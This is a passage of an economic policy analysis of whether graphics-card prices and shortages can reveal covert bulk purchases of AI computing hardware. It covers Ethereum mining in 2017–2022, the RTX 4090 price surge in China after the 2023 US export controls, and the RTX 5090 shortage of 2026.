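Wilson tested whether miners were the marginal buyers of particular cards. The test starts from a simple model. If miners compete freely, they bid up a card until its price equals everything they expect it to earn:

C = a × H × E × T

Here C is the card's price, a is the Ether paid out per day per unit of hashrate, H is the card's hashrate, E is the price of Ether, and T is the number of days the miner expects to keep mining. The model leaves out electricity costs and assumes that the miner's best guess of future Ether prices is today's price.

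Dividing both sides by H gives C ÷ H = a × E × T. The right-hand side is the same for every card, so all the cards whose prices miners set should cost the same per unit of hashrate. If a card costs more than this, its marginal buyer must value it for something else, such as playing games, and its price should not respond to the price of Ether. Wilson therefore predicted that only the cards with the lowest price per unit of hashrate would follow Ether's price from day to day.

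Shops had almost no RTX 30-series cards, so Wilson took prices from StockX, a resale site that handles only unused cards and receives each one before sending it to the buyer. The data cover four of Nvidia's Founders Edition cards from 3 June to 1 September 2021. For each card, Wilson regressed the daily percentage change in its price on the daily percentage change in Ether's price.

| Card | List price | Average resale price | Premium | Price per million hashes/s | Change in card price when Ether rises 1% | Daily variation explained |
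|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | $399 | $1,027 | 157% | $17.05 | 0.19% | 3.3% |
| RTX 3070 | $499 | $1,103 | 121% | $17.85 | 0.05% (not significant) | none |
| RTX 3080 | $699 | $1,661 | 138% | $16.97 | 0.22% | 7.7% |
| RTX 3090 | $1,499 | $2,308 | 54% | $19.05 | 0.08% (not significant) | 0.9% |

As predicted, the RTX 3080 and 3060 Ti, which were the cheapest per unit of hashrate, were the only cards whose prices had a statistically significant link with Ether.

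Wilson's data show that the RTX 3080 followed Ether to some extent, but they do not firmly show that the RTX 3070 followed it less. With only 90 daily observations, the RTX 3070's estimate is compatible with any true value from about −0.15 to 0.26, a range that includes the RTX 3080's estimate of 0.22.

The figures for the RTX 3060 Ti also look odd. It earned only 9 cents a day per million hashes per second, while the other three cards all earned 12 cents. If its listed earnings were right and its hashrate too high, it would have been the most expensive of the four for a miner, not the second cheapest. The hashrate is probably correct, since the two cards closest to it in speed are listed consistently by other measures, but one of Wilson's two successes depends on that hashrate.

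The model also predicts a stronger response than Wilson found. If miners set the price and nothing else changes, a 1 per cent rise in Ether should raise the card's price by 1 per cent, about five times the measured effect. Timing may be one reason, since StockX's prices were averages over roughly a day and need not line up with Ether's closing price. Miners may also have waited to see whether a rise would last.

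Ether's daily movements explained under 8 per cent of the daily variation in the RTX 3080's price. The Economist found second-hand card prices moving "nearly in lockstep" with Ether. These findings are compatible because two prices can rise and fall together over a year while their daily movements have little in common. The daily test is more demanding for somebody trying to identify a buyer, because any two prices that rise for a year will look related.

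Wilson then extended the data to 4 December 2021, by which time Ethereum's developers expected to end mining in the first half of 2022. The RTX 3080's response fell from 0.22 to 0.15, and the RTX 3060 Ti's was no longer significant. Gamers may have been replacing miners as the marginal buyers.

Wilson's approach suggests that analysts could recognise a bulk buyer by working out which cards offer each type of buyer the best value and checking whether those cards' prices rise the most. An AI developer would care more about memory than a miner would, but in 2021 the RTX 3090, with 24 GB, had by far the lowest premium of the four cards. That fits miners and gamers better than a rush to build AI clusters.

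This can narrow down the purpose of the purchases, but a secret state programme would want much the same cards as an ordinary AI company. The pattern also becomes less clear as buyers who can't get their first choice turn to the next-best card. In Wilson's data, the prices of all four cards per unit of hashrate rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.90. Wilson could also compare card prices with the price of Ether, a public measure of the miners' motive, but there is no similar daily market price for a state's demand for computing power.

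### Counting cards from the hashrate

Outsiders could also estimate the number of cards mining Ethereum from the network itself, without looking at shops. Solving the mining puzzle takes a predictable number of guesses on average, so anyone could estimate the network's total hashrate from the puzzle's difficulty and the time between solutions. Dividing that total by the hashrate of one card gives the number of cards needed to produce it.

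The same calculation works with payouts, because a card's share of the payouts is its share of the hashrate. The network paid a reward of 2 Ether every 13 seconds, which comes to about 6,650 rewards, or 13,300 Ether, a day. Wilson lists an RTX 3080 as earning 0.0031 Ether a day in September 2021. Dividing 13,300 by 0.0031 gives the network a hashrate equal to that of roughly 4.3 million RTX 3080s.

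The actual number of cards was probably higher. Many miners used slower models, and if every card had been an RTX 3060 Ti, the same hashrate would have taken 7 million of them. Miners also collected transaction fees, and if the 0.0031 Ether includes those fees, the total payout should too, which would raise the count further. Accounting for custom mining chips would lower the count.

Even a rough count like this can show whether miners had a few hundred thousand cards or several million. It could not have revealed an extra 30,000 RTX 3080s, which would have added only about 0.7 per cent to the network's hashrate.

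Miners had to publish their solutions to get paid, and each solution was evidence of the work behind it. Outsiders have no such record to count for a hidden AI cluster, because training a model produces a file that its owner can keep secret, though the cluster still uses electricity and gives off heat.

### The dispute over how many cards miners bought

Estimates of miners' purchases in 2017–18 differ widely, even though the hashrate was public. Nvidia launched a line of mining-only cards in May 2017 and reported $602 million in total sales from them. Chief executive Jensen Huang said in August that these cards met the vast majority of miners' demand, and in November he called cryptocurrency "small but not zero" for the company. But miners were also buying gaming cards, and Nvidia counted those sales as gaming revenue.

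| Source | Period | Sales to miners |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, mining-only cards | May 2017 to July 2018 | $602 million |
| Prysm Group, all Nvidia cards | May 2017 to July 2018 | $1,728 million |
| RBC Capital Markets, all Nvidia cards | February 2017 to July 2018 | $1,950 million |
| Jon Peddie Research, all manufacturers | 2017 | $776 million |

Investors who had lost money when Nvidia's shares fell in 2018 hired Prysm, an economic consultancy, to estimate the missing revenue. The majority opinion and dissent in *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp* (Fletcher and Sanchez, 2023), a US appeals court ruling, set out the method and its weaknesses. Prysm measured how much the hashrates of three popular currencies had grown each quarter and calculated that this growth would take 16.9 million GTX 1060s, a cheap Nvidia card. It then assumed that Nvidia had supplied 69 per cent of them and multiplied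 that number by the list price less a third for the retailers' margin.

Fletcher's majority opinion found this detailed enough for the case to proceed, partly because the investment bank RBC had independently reached a similar figure. Sanchez, dissenting, called Prysm's estimates "a series of educated guesses". The market share came from a study covering two quarters before the boom had properly begun. Sanchez pointed out that Prysm's revenue estimate did not change when the investors had to replace an earlier source for the share.

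Assuming that every miner used a GTX 1060 inflates the estimated number of cards because the GTX 1060 is slow. Its low price partly offsets this in the revenue figure.

*Jon Peddie Research adds cryptomining to its data* put miners' purchases in 2017 at just over 3 million cards from all manufacturers. That is less than a fifth of Prysm's number, although Prysm's period was longer and ran into 2018. Peddie also named AMD as the main beneficiary, which is hard to reconcile with an internal Nvidia study quoted in the investors' complaint. That study found that miners in China alone had bought 1.5 million of Nvidia's gaming cards in the first eight months of 2017. If AMD sold more than half of Peddie's 3 million, almost nothing is left for Nvidia's sales to miners in the rest of the world or the rest of the year, so at least one of these figures must be badly wrong.

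It is unclear how much even Nvidia knew about mining purchases. According to the complaint, software supplied with the cards reported how people were using them, and a former marketing executive recalled monthly reports in which miners accounted for over 60 per cent of gaming card sales. But the SEC found that Nvidia could not track which gaming cards people had bought for mining, or when, and that its staff could only estimate this from various assumptions.

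Those estimates were still high enough for the SEC to conclude that mining was a significant factor in the growth of Nvidia's gaming revenue, which rose 52 per cent year on year in one quarter and 25 per cent in the next. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty for failing to disclose this, without admitting or denying the findings.

The courts are unlikely to settle the number. In November 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay the investors $290 million while denying wrongdoing, according to *Nvidia Agrees to Pay $290 Million to Settle 2018 Lawsuit* (Faisal, 2026). A judge still has to approve the deal, and the first hearing is due in February 2027. If a manufacturer with daily sales data could not give an agreed figure for purchases of this size, an outsider with only shop prices would do worse.

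### Orders that never reached a shop

Many of the miners' cards never passed through ordinary shops. A former Nvidia account manager in China told the investors' lawyers that mining companies had ordered 50,000 or 100,000 gaming cards at a time from board makers. Another former employee said that groups of miners had come to Nvidia's headquarters in California about twice a month to buy gaming cards in bulk, and that Nvidia had referred them to a distributor. A third said that a retailer in Moscow had sold 2,000 cards to a single customer.

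No court has tested these accounts, but if they are roughly right, a single order for 30,000 cards would have been unremarkable in 2017. A state could have placed it through a front company that claimed to be mining. Mining would also have been an innocent explanation for a warehouse full of gaming cards. When Nvidia changed its driver licence in January 2018 to keep gaming cards out of data centres, it made an exception for cryptocurrency mining.

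Covert accumulation is therefore hardest to detect during a mining boom, which makes a boom a good time to attempt it. A state may consider the cover worth the high premium, even if it adds about $30 million to a $30 million order.

### When the miners stopped buying

When each boom ended, the shortage became a glut. As Ether fell in 2018, miners stopped buying and some sold their used cards, leaving what Huang called a "crypto hangover". By August, according to the complaint, Nvidia's inventories had grown by more than 36 per cent to $1.09 billion. In November the company said that for one quarter it would ship no more of the mid-range gaming chips miners had favoured.

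Card prices took longer to fall than Nvidia had expected, which slowed sales of the surplus stock. High prices can thus outlast the purchases that caused them, and an observer may think a bulk buyer is still active after the buying has stopped.

The boom ended more abruptly in 2022. Ether's price had already crashed by 15 September, when Ethereum switched to proof of stake. Under this system, people earn the right to add payments by depositing Ether instead of solving puzzles, so the network no longer used graphics cards. Wilson had expected some miners to turn to smaller currencies, but those could not pay everyone who had been mining Ether.

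If the network was still about as large as in September 2021, the end of Ethereum mining meant that miners lost their main source of income from the equivalent of more than 4 million RTX 3080s at once. A stockpiler could have collected 30,000 cards by buying one in every 140. As in any glut, the only effect on prices would have been that they fell slightly less. Ethereum's hashrate, the only public measure of how many cards miners were running, disappeared the same day those cards became available to other buyers.

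## The RTX 4090 price surge in China, 2023–2024

The RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022, a month after Ethereum miners stopped needing graphics cards, and was easy to find for most of the following year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 4090 cards are reportedly being hoarded for sale to China*, cards of its generation generally sold at or slightly below list price. In October 2023 the United States announced that it would restrict exports of the card to China, and within two days traders in Shenzhen were asking about 50 per cent more than the launch price. The suspected bulk buyers were AI developers, so the episode resembles covert accumulation more closely than the mining booms do.

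### What the rule said about the RTX 4090

The US Bureau of Industry and Security announced the restriction on 17 October 2023. The full text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), scores each chip by speed times number of bits, the alternative measure in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Chips scoring 4,800 or more would need a licence for export to China and many other countries. The RTX 4090 scores 5,285, about 10 per cent over the limit.

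The exception that IAPS described let exporters of gaming cards over the limit notify the Bureau of Industry and Security instead of applying for a licence. The Bureau then had 25 days to decide whether to allow the shipment. The exporter also needed a written purchase order and could not sell to military users. The Bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a press release from the same day, explained that the notifications would cover "a small number of high-end gaming chips" and give officials a better view of shipments. This suggests that American officials did not expect to learn from the market who was buying these cards.

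Press accounts contradict each other on whether the RTX 4090 was banned. On 17 October, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the card would need a licence, as would data-centre GPUs such as the H100. Nvidia did not mention the exemption for consumer chips, and newspapers reported a ban. Two days later, in *US export controls cause Nvidia RTX 4090 prices to soar in China*, Zhu described the exemption as a surprising reversal, although the Bureau had announced it along with the rule.

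On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately to chips designed or marketed for data centres. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) names five of them, and the RTX 4090 is not among them. Thubron inferred from this, in *Nvidia RTX 4090 looks to have escaped China ban*, that the card was probably exempt. But the government had brought the date forward only for data-centre chips, so the original date still applied to gaming cards. That date was 17 November according to the published rule and 16 November according to the press release.

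Exporters could therefore ship RTX 4090s to China without a licence under this rule until mid-November 2023. After that, they had to get a licence or notify the Bureau and receive no objection. The rule seems to have worked much like a ban. Fortune (2024) reported in February that the US government had not granted Nvidia a licence to ship restricted products to China, and by then Nvidia was selling a slower card there instead. It is unclear whether anyone used the notification route for the RTX 4090.

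The month's notice gave buyers time to stock up. The Bureau knew this could happen. In the rule, it defended the short notice for its 2022 controls by saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. Nvidia apparently used the month too, moving a substantial inventory of RTX 4090s and the chips that go into them to China before the restrictions began, according to TechPowerUp.

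### The first few days of prices

For *Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs Sell Out, Prices Soar*, Zheng and Fan (2023) spoke to vendors in Shanghai and Shenzhen about the surge. For *Tech war*, Cao collected prices from merchants in Shanghai and from online shops. TechCentral carried a Bloomberg report on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. The last row of the table comes from Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*, which gives the price in dollars.

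| Date | Where | Price (yuan) | Premium over launch price | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2022 | China | 12,999 | none | List price |
| 18 October 2023 | Electronics market, Shanghai | up to 15,000 | up to 15% | Merchants' account |
| 19 October | Huaqiangbei market, Shenzhen | 20,000 | 54% | Vendors' account |
| 19 October | Online platforms | 16,500 to 29,999 | 27% to 131% | Asking price |
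| About 19 October | Third-party online stores | about 40,000 to 50,000 | 208% to 285% | Asking price |
| 20 October | Taobao | up to 29,000 | up to 123% | Asking price |
| Late November | China, seller not named | about 19,700 ($2,700) | 52% | Unclear |

None of these figures is a recorded sale. For the 2021 shortage, Wilson could use prices from a resale site that handled each card, but nothing similar seems to exist for China in 2023. An online seller can ask 50,000 yuan without finding a buyer, and someone holding a card until the price rises loses nothing by listing it at an unrealistically high price. The market traders' figures are probably closer to what people paid, though the traders also stood to gain from talk of a shortage.

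The asking prices misled even the reporters. Zheng and Fan write that the retail price had more than doubled, which is true of the most expensive online offers but not of the 20,000 yuan that their own sources in Shenzhen quoted. Tom's Hardware's *China Prices for RTX 4090 Cards Double* relays a survey of Chinese online shops in which most of the popular ones had sold out and the rest commonly charged twice the launch price. An index built from shops with stock would have shown a premium of 100 per cent on a day when a buyer in Huaqiangbei could apparently get a card at a premium of 50 per cent.

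The apparent shortage is just as hard to interpret. On 19 October Nvidia removed the RTX 4090 from its official store on the shopping site JD.com, and Asus, MSI and Colorful withdrew their cards from their own online stores. A program counting products in stock would have recorded a severe stockout, but the sellers had taken the cards down themselves. Complete PCs containing the RTX 4090 were still on sale the next day.

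The price jumped before anything had reduced the supply of cards. Exporters had another month to ship them, and Nvidia was reportedly hurrying to do so. Traders were responding to a shortage they expected. Vendors told Zheng and Fan that people were hoarding cards to resell later and that ordinary demand had not risen. Some called the hoarding a gamble, since the price could fall back if Washington reversed its decision. These vendors knew about the hoarding first-hand because they were doing some of it, but they may not have known what their larger customers wanted the cards for.

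### The spread to other countries and other cards

American prices also rose, though by much less, and the rise began before the rule. RTX 4090s from board makers had gone up by about $50 over the previous month in the United States, with similar increases in Europe. A few days after the announcement, PC Gamer's *RTX 4090 prices in US tick upwards as China ban approaches* reported that the cheapest RTX 4090 on Newegg cost $1,699, 6 per cent more than the $1,599 list price, at which the card had been easy to buy only days earlier.

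The shortage got worse in November. Blake, in *Nvidia RTX 4090 prices are skyrocketing as stocks run seriously low*, found that every model of the card was out of stock at some American retailers and that one Zotac card had risen from $1,650 in September to $1,930. Many other Nvidia and AMD cards still sold at or below list price, so the cause was specific to the RTX 4090. Just before the Black Friday sales, the card reached about $2,000, a premium of 25 per cent. During the sales it was available again for $1,670, or 4 per cent over list, although another Tom's Hardware article from that autumn listed cards from $2,399. An outside observer could therefore have estimated the American premium at anywhere from 4 to 50 per cent, depending on the day and the shop.

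Several things could have caused the American shortage. Nvidia's shipments to China may have left fewer cards for other markets, as TechPowerUp suggested. Traders may also have bought cards in American shops to smuggle them into China. But the rule also disrupted production, because board makers could no longer assemble RTX 4090s in China, and Colorful had no factories anywhere else. This disruption alone would have made the card scarce for a while, even if nobody had diverted any to AI clusters.

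The evidence of hoarding abroad is thin. In November a user of X posted photographs of piles of RTX 4090s, seemingly hundreds of cards, that reportedly belonged to a trader in Vietnam who meant to sell them in China. Tom's Hardware did not explain how the trader planned to get them across the border, but the route is plausible. The American rule covered Vietnam, but exporters could use the exception to send gaming cards there without notifying the Bureau. Only the onward shipment to China required notification, which a smuggler would not give.

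Demand in China also moved to other cards. The RTX 4080 became more expensive, though by less than the RTX 4090, and the RTX 3090, a card from 2020, rose by 40 per cent to $986. The RTX 3090 was slow enough to escape the new rule, so buyers had no reason to fear that shipments would stop. A gamer who could not get an RTX 4090 would normally prefer the newer RTX 4080, but the RTX 3090 has 24 GB of memory, as much as the RTX 4090, while the RTX 4080 has only 16 GB. If we ask, as Wilson does, which buyer gets the best value from each card, AI developers seem the likelier buyers of the RTX 3090.

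The RTX 3090's price rise is weak evidence, since Tom's Hardware does not say how many cards changed hands or when the earlier price applied. Speculators who expected AI developers to want the card would also have pushed up its price. The evidence for AMD's RX 7900 XTX, which also has 24 GB, is weaker still. Tom's Hardware says that it benefited from the RTX 4090's troubles but gives no price. A reader commented below the article that they had bought one for $989 and saw it at $1,189 or more the next day, but Black Friday sales were ending at the time.

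### Workshops that rebuilt the cards for servers

Better evidence that AI developers were using gaming cards came from the workshops that converted them. In November 2023, a user of Baidu's discussion forum Tieba visited one and posted photographs. Workers were removing the graphics chip and memory from RTX 4090s and mounting them on a different circuit board with a slimmer cooler.

The conversion replaces the card's original cooler, which is so big that it can block four expansion slots, with a blower, a fan that pushes air out through one end. The converted card needs only two slots, so four or more fit in one server. The factory sold the leftover boards and coolers second-hand, sometimes for less than $50. A large supply of stripped RTX 4090 coolers for sale is a more specific sign of AI use than any price, because gamers have no reason to remove them.

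The photographs show pallets of Gainward and Palit cards, and others from Asus, Colorful, Zotac and Gigabyte. Wccftech counted several hundred Palit cards in one picture. The factory reportedly received the cards before the export restrictions began. If so, some of the bulk buying took place before or during the October surge, and the late-November price is a poor indicator of it.

The Financial Times provided the only figures that come close to a count. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI*, the newspaper reported in January 2024 that factories and workshops were dismantling thousands of Nvidia gaming cards a month. It had spoken to two factory managers and two chip buyers. One manager said his factory alone had taken apart more than 4,000 cards in December, about four times as many as in November.

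If all 4,000 cards were RTX 4090s, their combined computing capacity matched that of roughly 670 H100s at 16-bit precision, or 1,300 at 8-bit precision. At December's rate, this factory would have needed seven and a half months to convert 30,000 cards, and three factories of the same size would have needed two and a half. So it is quite possible that tens of thousands of cards were converted over the winter. But nobody has published a count of the factories, and one manager's figures for two months are a poor basis for estimating a national total.

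The number of conversions also differs from the number of new cards bought for AI. Some factories were rebuilding RTX 3080s that had probably been used by miners, and buying those cards would not have affected shop prices in 2023. An RTX 4090 also works for AI without conversion, so a laboratory with enough room could use unmodified cards.

Accounts of who bought the cards differ. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* says that the main buyers were "public enterprises" and small AI laboratories, which sounds as if the Chinese state was involved. TrendForce's *Chinese Companies Reportedly Disassembling NVIDIA Gaming Cards for AI Development* (2024), summarising the same Financial Times article, says "listed companies" instead of "public enterprises", meaning companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange, which is probably what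 the sources meant. Either way, the customers had failed to buy enough data-centre GPUs before the October rule and were not trying to evade treaty inspections.

Some observers doubted that AI demand was driving the shortage. The Tom's Hardware article that described the photographs predicted that the high prices would be temporary because AI companies were not buying up gaming cards as miners had. Critics also pointed to the cards' slow connections and weakness at high-precision calculations. These are good reasons to prefer an H100, but Chinese laboratories could no longer legally import one.

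### The RTX 4090 D and the rest of 2024

In December 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D, a cut-down version of the card for China. Under the rule, a gaming card that scored below 4,800 needed neither a licence nor a notification. Nvidia had to reduce the RTX 4090's score by just over 9 per cent to get under that limit. The new card was expected to be about 5 per cent slower in games.

The conversion factories bought batches of the RTX 4090 D almost immediately to test them. One manager called the difference in performance "significant" and suggested that the card might not be suitable for training large language models, but it is hard to see why. If the card's score was just below the limit, 33,000 of the new cards would match 30,000 of the old ones, and a laboratory that could tolerate the RTX 4090's slow connections could presumably manage with 3,000 extra cards.

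Later events suggest that the doubts were exaggerated. In 2025, data centres in China were selling RTX 4090 Ds with 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount, for 20,000 to 40,000 yuan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*. Tom's Hardware was not sure whether anyone had ever used the cards. TechRadar's *Data centers in China are dumping rare 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*, citing the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, describes them as cards that AI centres had deployed and no longer needed. In either case, someone had collected the cards for AI, and the public saw them only when their owners wanted to sell them.

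After the RTX 4090 D went on sale, the original card's price in China became a worse guide to demand for computing power, because bulk buyers could legally import nearly the same product. Comparing the two cards' prices through 2024 might have shown whether buyers still badly wanted the faster one. But nobody seems to have published a continuous series of Chinese prices for that year, so it is unclear whether or when the October 2023 premium disappeared.

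Nvidia's accounts do not supply the missing information. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* shows that gaming revenue from November 2023 to January 2024 was flat compared with the previous quarter. But 30,000 RTX 4090s cost about $48 million at list price, a small amount in a business that takes in billions of dollars a quarter. Any cards Nvidia rushed to China in October would also have counted toward the previous quarter's revenue.

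By late 2024, the RTX 4090 was expensive in the United States for another reason. Digital Trends, which had published Blake's article a year earlier, relayed reports that Nvidia had stopped making the card to prepare for its next generation. The cheapest one it found on Amazon was nearly $2,000, about the same price as in November 2023, when the high price was attributed to the Chinese market.

### How many diverted cards the price implies

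An outsider could not have reliably estimated the number of diverted cards from the October prices, because the result depends heavily on which price is used. In the earlier illustration, shops normally sell 12,000 cards a month, imports do not respond, and the elasticities are 1 for demand and 0.5 for supply. Using the exact version of the formula, which is needed for such large price changes, the Shanghai price of 15,000 yuan implies purchases of about 2,500 extra cards a month. The Shenzhen price a day later implies 7,000, and the highest asking price implies 20,000.

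All three estimates wrongly attribute the increase to purchases that would take weeks to carry out, even though the price moved within a day or two of an announcement. Using the figure of 20,000 cards a month, the observer would have warned of a stockpile of tens of thousands based on a few online listings.

The late-November price is less likely to reflect the first panic, but gamers competing for the remaining cards could still account for the whole premium. The price was about 52 per cent above launch, assuming that Tom's Hardware had not simply repeated October's figure, which was also just over $2,700. The rule had now taken effect, and a fall in legal imports raises the price even without AI purchases. With the same demand elasticity of 1, deliveries need to fall by only about a third to keep the price at that level, and they probably fell much further after mid-November.

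AI developers certainly bought some of the cards, since the factories had customers, but the documented amount is too small to detect from the price. If the 4,000 cards that one factory dismantled in December had all been new RTX 4090s, they would have added 6.7 per cent to the illustrative world sales of 60,000 a month and raised the price by about 4 per cent. Even the effect of ten times as many would be difficult to separate from those of the rule, the hoarding and the interrupted production, which all raised the card's price in the same weeks.

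The Chinese prices of 2023 are consistent with anywhere from a few thousand to tens of thousands of diverted cards. The forum photographs and the factory managers' interviews, both from people who had been inside the workshops, narrow that range a little.

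## Other causes of the same pattern, and the RTX 5090 shortage of 2026

The RTX 4090's price in China rose for several reasons at once, which is normal. Gaming cards have at least nine confounders, which are causes other than covert accumulation that produce the same price or stock pattern. Several coincided in the shortage of the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card since January 2025. Its American price rose from $1,999 to more than $8,000 by October 2026, and no public evidence connects the rise to a secret state buyer.

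### The traces that other causes leave

The table compares the confounders with covert accumulation, which is in the top row.

| Cause | Models that rise | Where | How fast | Shipments of gaming cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert accumulation | Fast cards with a lot of memory | Where the buyer shops, then elsewhere | Weeks to months, or too slowly to notice | Steady or rising |
| Memory shortage | Most recent cards | Worldwide | Months | Fall |
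| Production moved to workstation or data-centre products | Cards that need the same chip or memory | Worldwide | Months | Fall |
| Launch of a new card | The new card | Worldwide | At once, then fades | Rise |
| Tariff | All imported cards | One country | Days to weeks around a published date | Rise before the date, fall after it |
| Weaker currency | All imported goods | One currency area | Weeks to months | Little change |
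| End of holiday sales | Discounted cards | Countries that hold the sales | Days, at the same time each year | Fall from a seasonal peak |
| Resellers | Scarce cards that shops sell at list price | Where shops hold their prices down | Hours to days | Little change |
| Rumour of a new rule | Cards the rule would cover | The affected country first | Days | Rise if exporters hurry |
| Open commercial AI demand | Fast cards with a lot of memory | Where the buyers shop, then elsewhere | Weeks to months | Steady or rising |

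Comparing prices across countries and models is the easiest way to spot a tariff or a weak currency, because both raise the price of every imported card in one country. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU prices spike in Japan* compared a photograph of one Japanese shop's prices with Amazon's American listings and found that the cards cost between 6 and 41 per cent more in Japan. A weak yen would have raised all the prices by a similar percentage, so it can't explain such a wide range. Japanese shelf prices also include a 10 per cent consumption tax, while American listings leave out sales tax, so this difference may account for the entire 6 per cent gap.

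A price spike in one country can also affect a card that no stockpiler would want, such as the RTX 5050, Nvidia's entry-level model. According to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), the cheapest RTX 5050 in the United States went from $310 to $420 in a month, while its price barely moved in most other countries. A tariff would have raised the prices of other models too, so the most likely reason is that the cheapest version sold out.

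Holiday sales can mislead observers in two ways. Prices jump when the sales end, as the RTX 4090's history around Black Friday 2023 suggests. Prices also look high when shops skip the usual discounts, because an observer who compares them with last year's sale prices will see a rise even if the normal price hasn't changed. *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (Bendle, 2026) gives the lack of discounts as one reason cards stayed expensive that summer.

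Memory shortages, shifts in production and commercial AI demand are much harder to rule out because they last for months and affect many countries at once. All three may have raised the price of the RTX 5090 in 2026.

### The RTX 5090's price from launch to December 2026

Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 on 30 January 2025 at $1,999, or 2,329 euros in Germany. Hintze's *Preis der Nvidia RTX 5090 geht durch die Decke* reports that Germans could buy it for close to the list price until August 2025, and that its price began rising sharply no later than January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* reports that the cheapest one in the United States cost $2,250 in September 2025 and $4,999 a year later.

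By 14 September 2026, almost all of US online retailers' own RTX 5090 stock had gone in less than a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. Third-party sellers on Newegg and Amazon still offered the card, but one had an average rating of 2.8 out of 5, and recent customers of another complained that their orders had never arrived.

In October, *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand* (Lilly, 2026) found only four versions of the RTX 5090 in stock at the American chain Best Buy. A week later the card was missing from Nvidia's own store, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*. In Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei market, prices changed so quickly that merchants' quotes were valid only at the moment they gave them, according to Yicai Global's *Prices of High-End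 Consumer Discrete Graphics Cards at Shenzhen Huaqiangbei Market Rise* (2026).

Stock returned in November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* noted that Newegg itself was selling 11 of the 21 models. By the end of the month, Schilling wrote in *GeForce RTX 5090* that prices were falling again and questioned how far they would fall. In early December, PlayGround.ru's *GeForce RTX 5090 подешевела почти на 15% за месяц* reported that the price had fallen almost 15 per cent in a month.

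| Date | Price | Premium over $1,999 | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $1,999 | none | List price |
| September 2025 | $2,250 | 13% | Cheapest in the US |
| June 2026 | $4,299 | 115% | US median |
| 1 September 2026 | $4,999 | 150% | Cheapest in the US, with a game and a power supply |
| Early September 2026 | $5,199 | 160% | Lowest US price in a price tracker |
| 14 September 2026 | $6,395 to $9,500 | 220% to 375% | US third-party sellers |
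| 10 October 2026 | $8,045 | 302% | Cheapest at Best Buy |
| 17 October 2026 | $8,500 | 325% | Amazon |
| 26 October 2026 | over 50,000 yuan (about $7,500) | over 275% | Shenzhen merchants' account |
| 15 November 2026 | $6,599 | 230% | Cheapest at Newegg |

These prices are not directly comparable. The figures rise by 21 per cent between June and early September, but the June figure is a median and the September one a minimum, so the true increase was larger. The next rise, from $5,199 to at least $6,395, is partly because shops had sold out and only third-party sellers still had cards. Increases also varied by version. In the year to September 2026, the price of the cheapest RTX 5090 rose by 122 per cent, while that of Asus's expensive ROG Astral version rose by 79 per cent.

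A tariff or a weak currency can't have been the main cause, because the card cost almost the same in Germany and the United States. At the start of September, the cheapest one in Germany cost 4,850 euros (about $5,620), or about $4,720 without the 19 per cent German sales tax. The $4,999 American offer included $205 of extras, so the card itself cost $4,794. Connor (2026), in *GPU prices are now 28% above MSRP on average*, gives an average RTX 5090 premium of 136 per cent across ten countries. Added to the American list price, that premium also gives about $4,720.

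The card apparently cost no more in Shenzhen in late October than it had in American shops earlier that month. If smugglers had been buying out American shops to supply China, the Chinese price should have been higher, by enough to cover their costs and risks. This is weak evidence, since "more than 50,000 yuan" could mean much more and nobody knows how many cards sold at either price.

### How the memory shortage reached graphics cards

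AI data centres need a lot of memory, and manufacturers earn more by supplying them than by supplying consumers. Lilly recalls that Micron, a large American memory maker, wound down its consumer brand Crucial for this reason. Nvidia and AMD sell the graphics chip and its memory together to the makers of gaming cards, so they soon pay more when memory prices rise. According to TechSpot (2026), card prices were at their lowest in November 2025, and by July 2026 the memory crisis had lasted eight months.

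In July 2026, the latest increase in memory prices reportedly added about 600 yuan to the cost of an 8 GB card, 900 yuan for 12 GB and 1,200 yuan for 16 GB, or 75 yuan per gigabyte, according to TechSpot's *Graphics card prices jump by up to 20% in China* (2026). At that rate, a 32 GB RTX 5090 would cost 2,400 yuan (about $355) more. The American price rose by at least $900 between June and early September, so this one increase explains well under half of the rise. But memory prices were still rising, and analysts expected further rises of 40 to 50 per cent in the third quarter and 30 to 40 per cent in the fourth.

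Card prices in China also rose by more than the reported cost of memory. MSI raised the price of one RTX 5080 model from 9,999 to 11,999 yuan in a week, but its 16 GB of memory accounted for only 1,200 yuan of the increase. More expensive circuit boards, coolers and packaging may explain some of the rest. Some distributors and smaller shops were also reportedly hoarding cards or taking them off sale in the hope of charging more later.

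A memory shortage also reduces the number of cards manufacturers can make, which may raise prices more than the higher cost of memory does. Early in 2026, Wccftech (2026) reported that Nvidia and AMD were adjusting the supply of each model according to demand and the amount of memory it used. One RTX 5090 uses 32 GB of memory, enough for four RTX 5060s. If the demand elasticity is 1, as in the earlier example, halving the supply of a card doubles its price even if nobody is buying more than usual.

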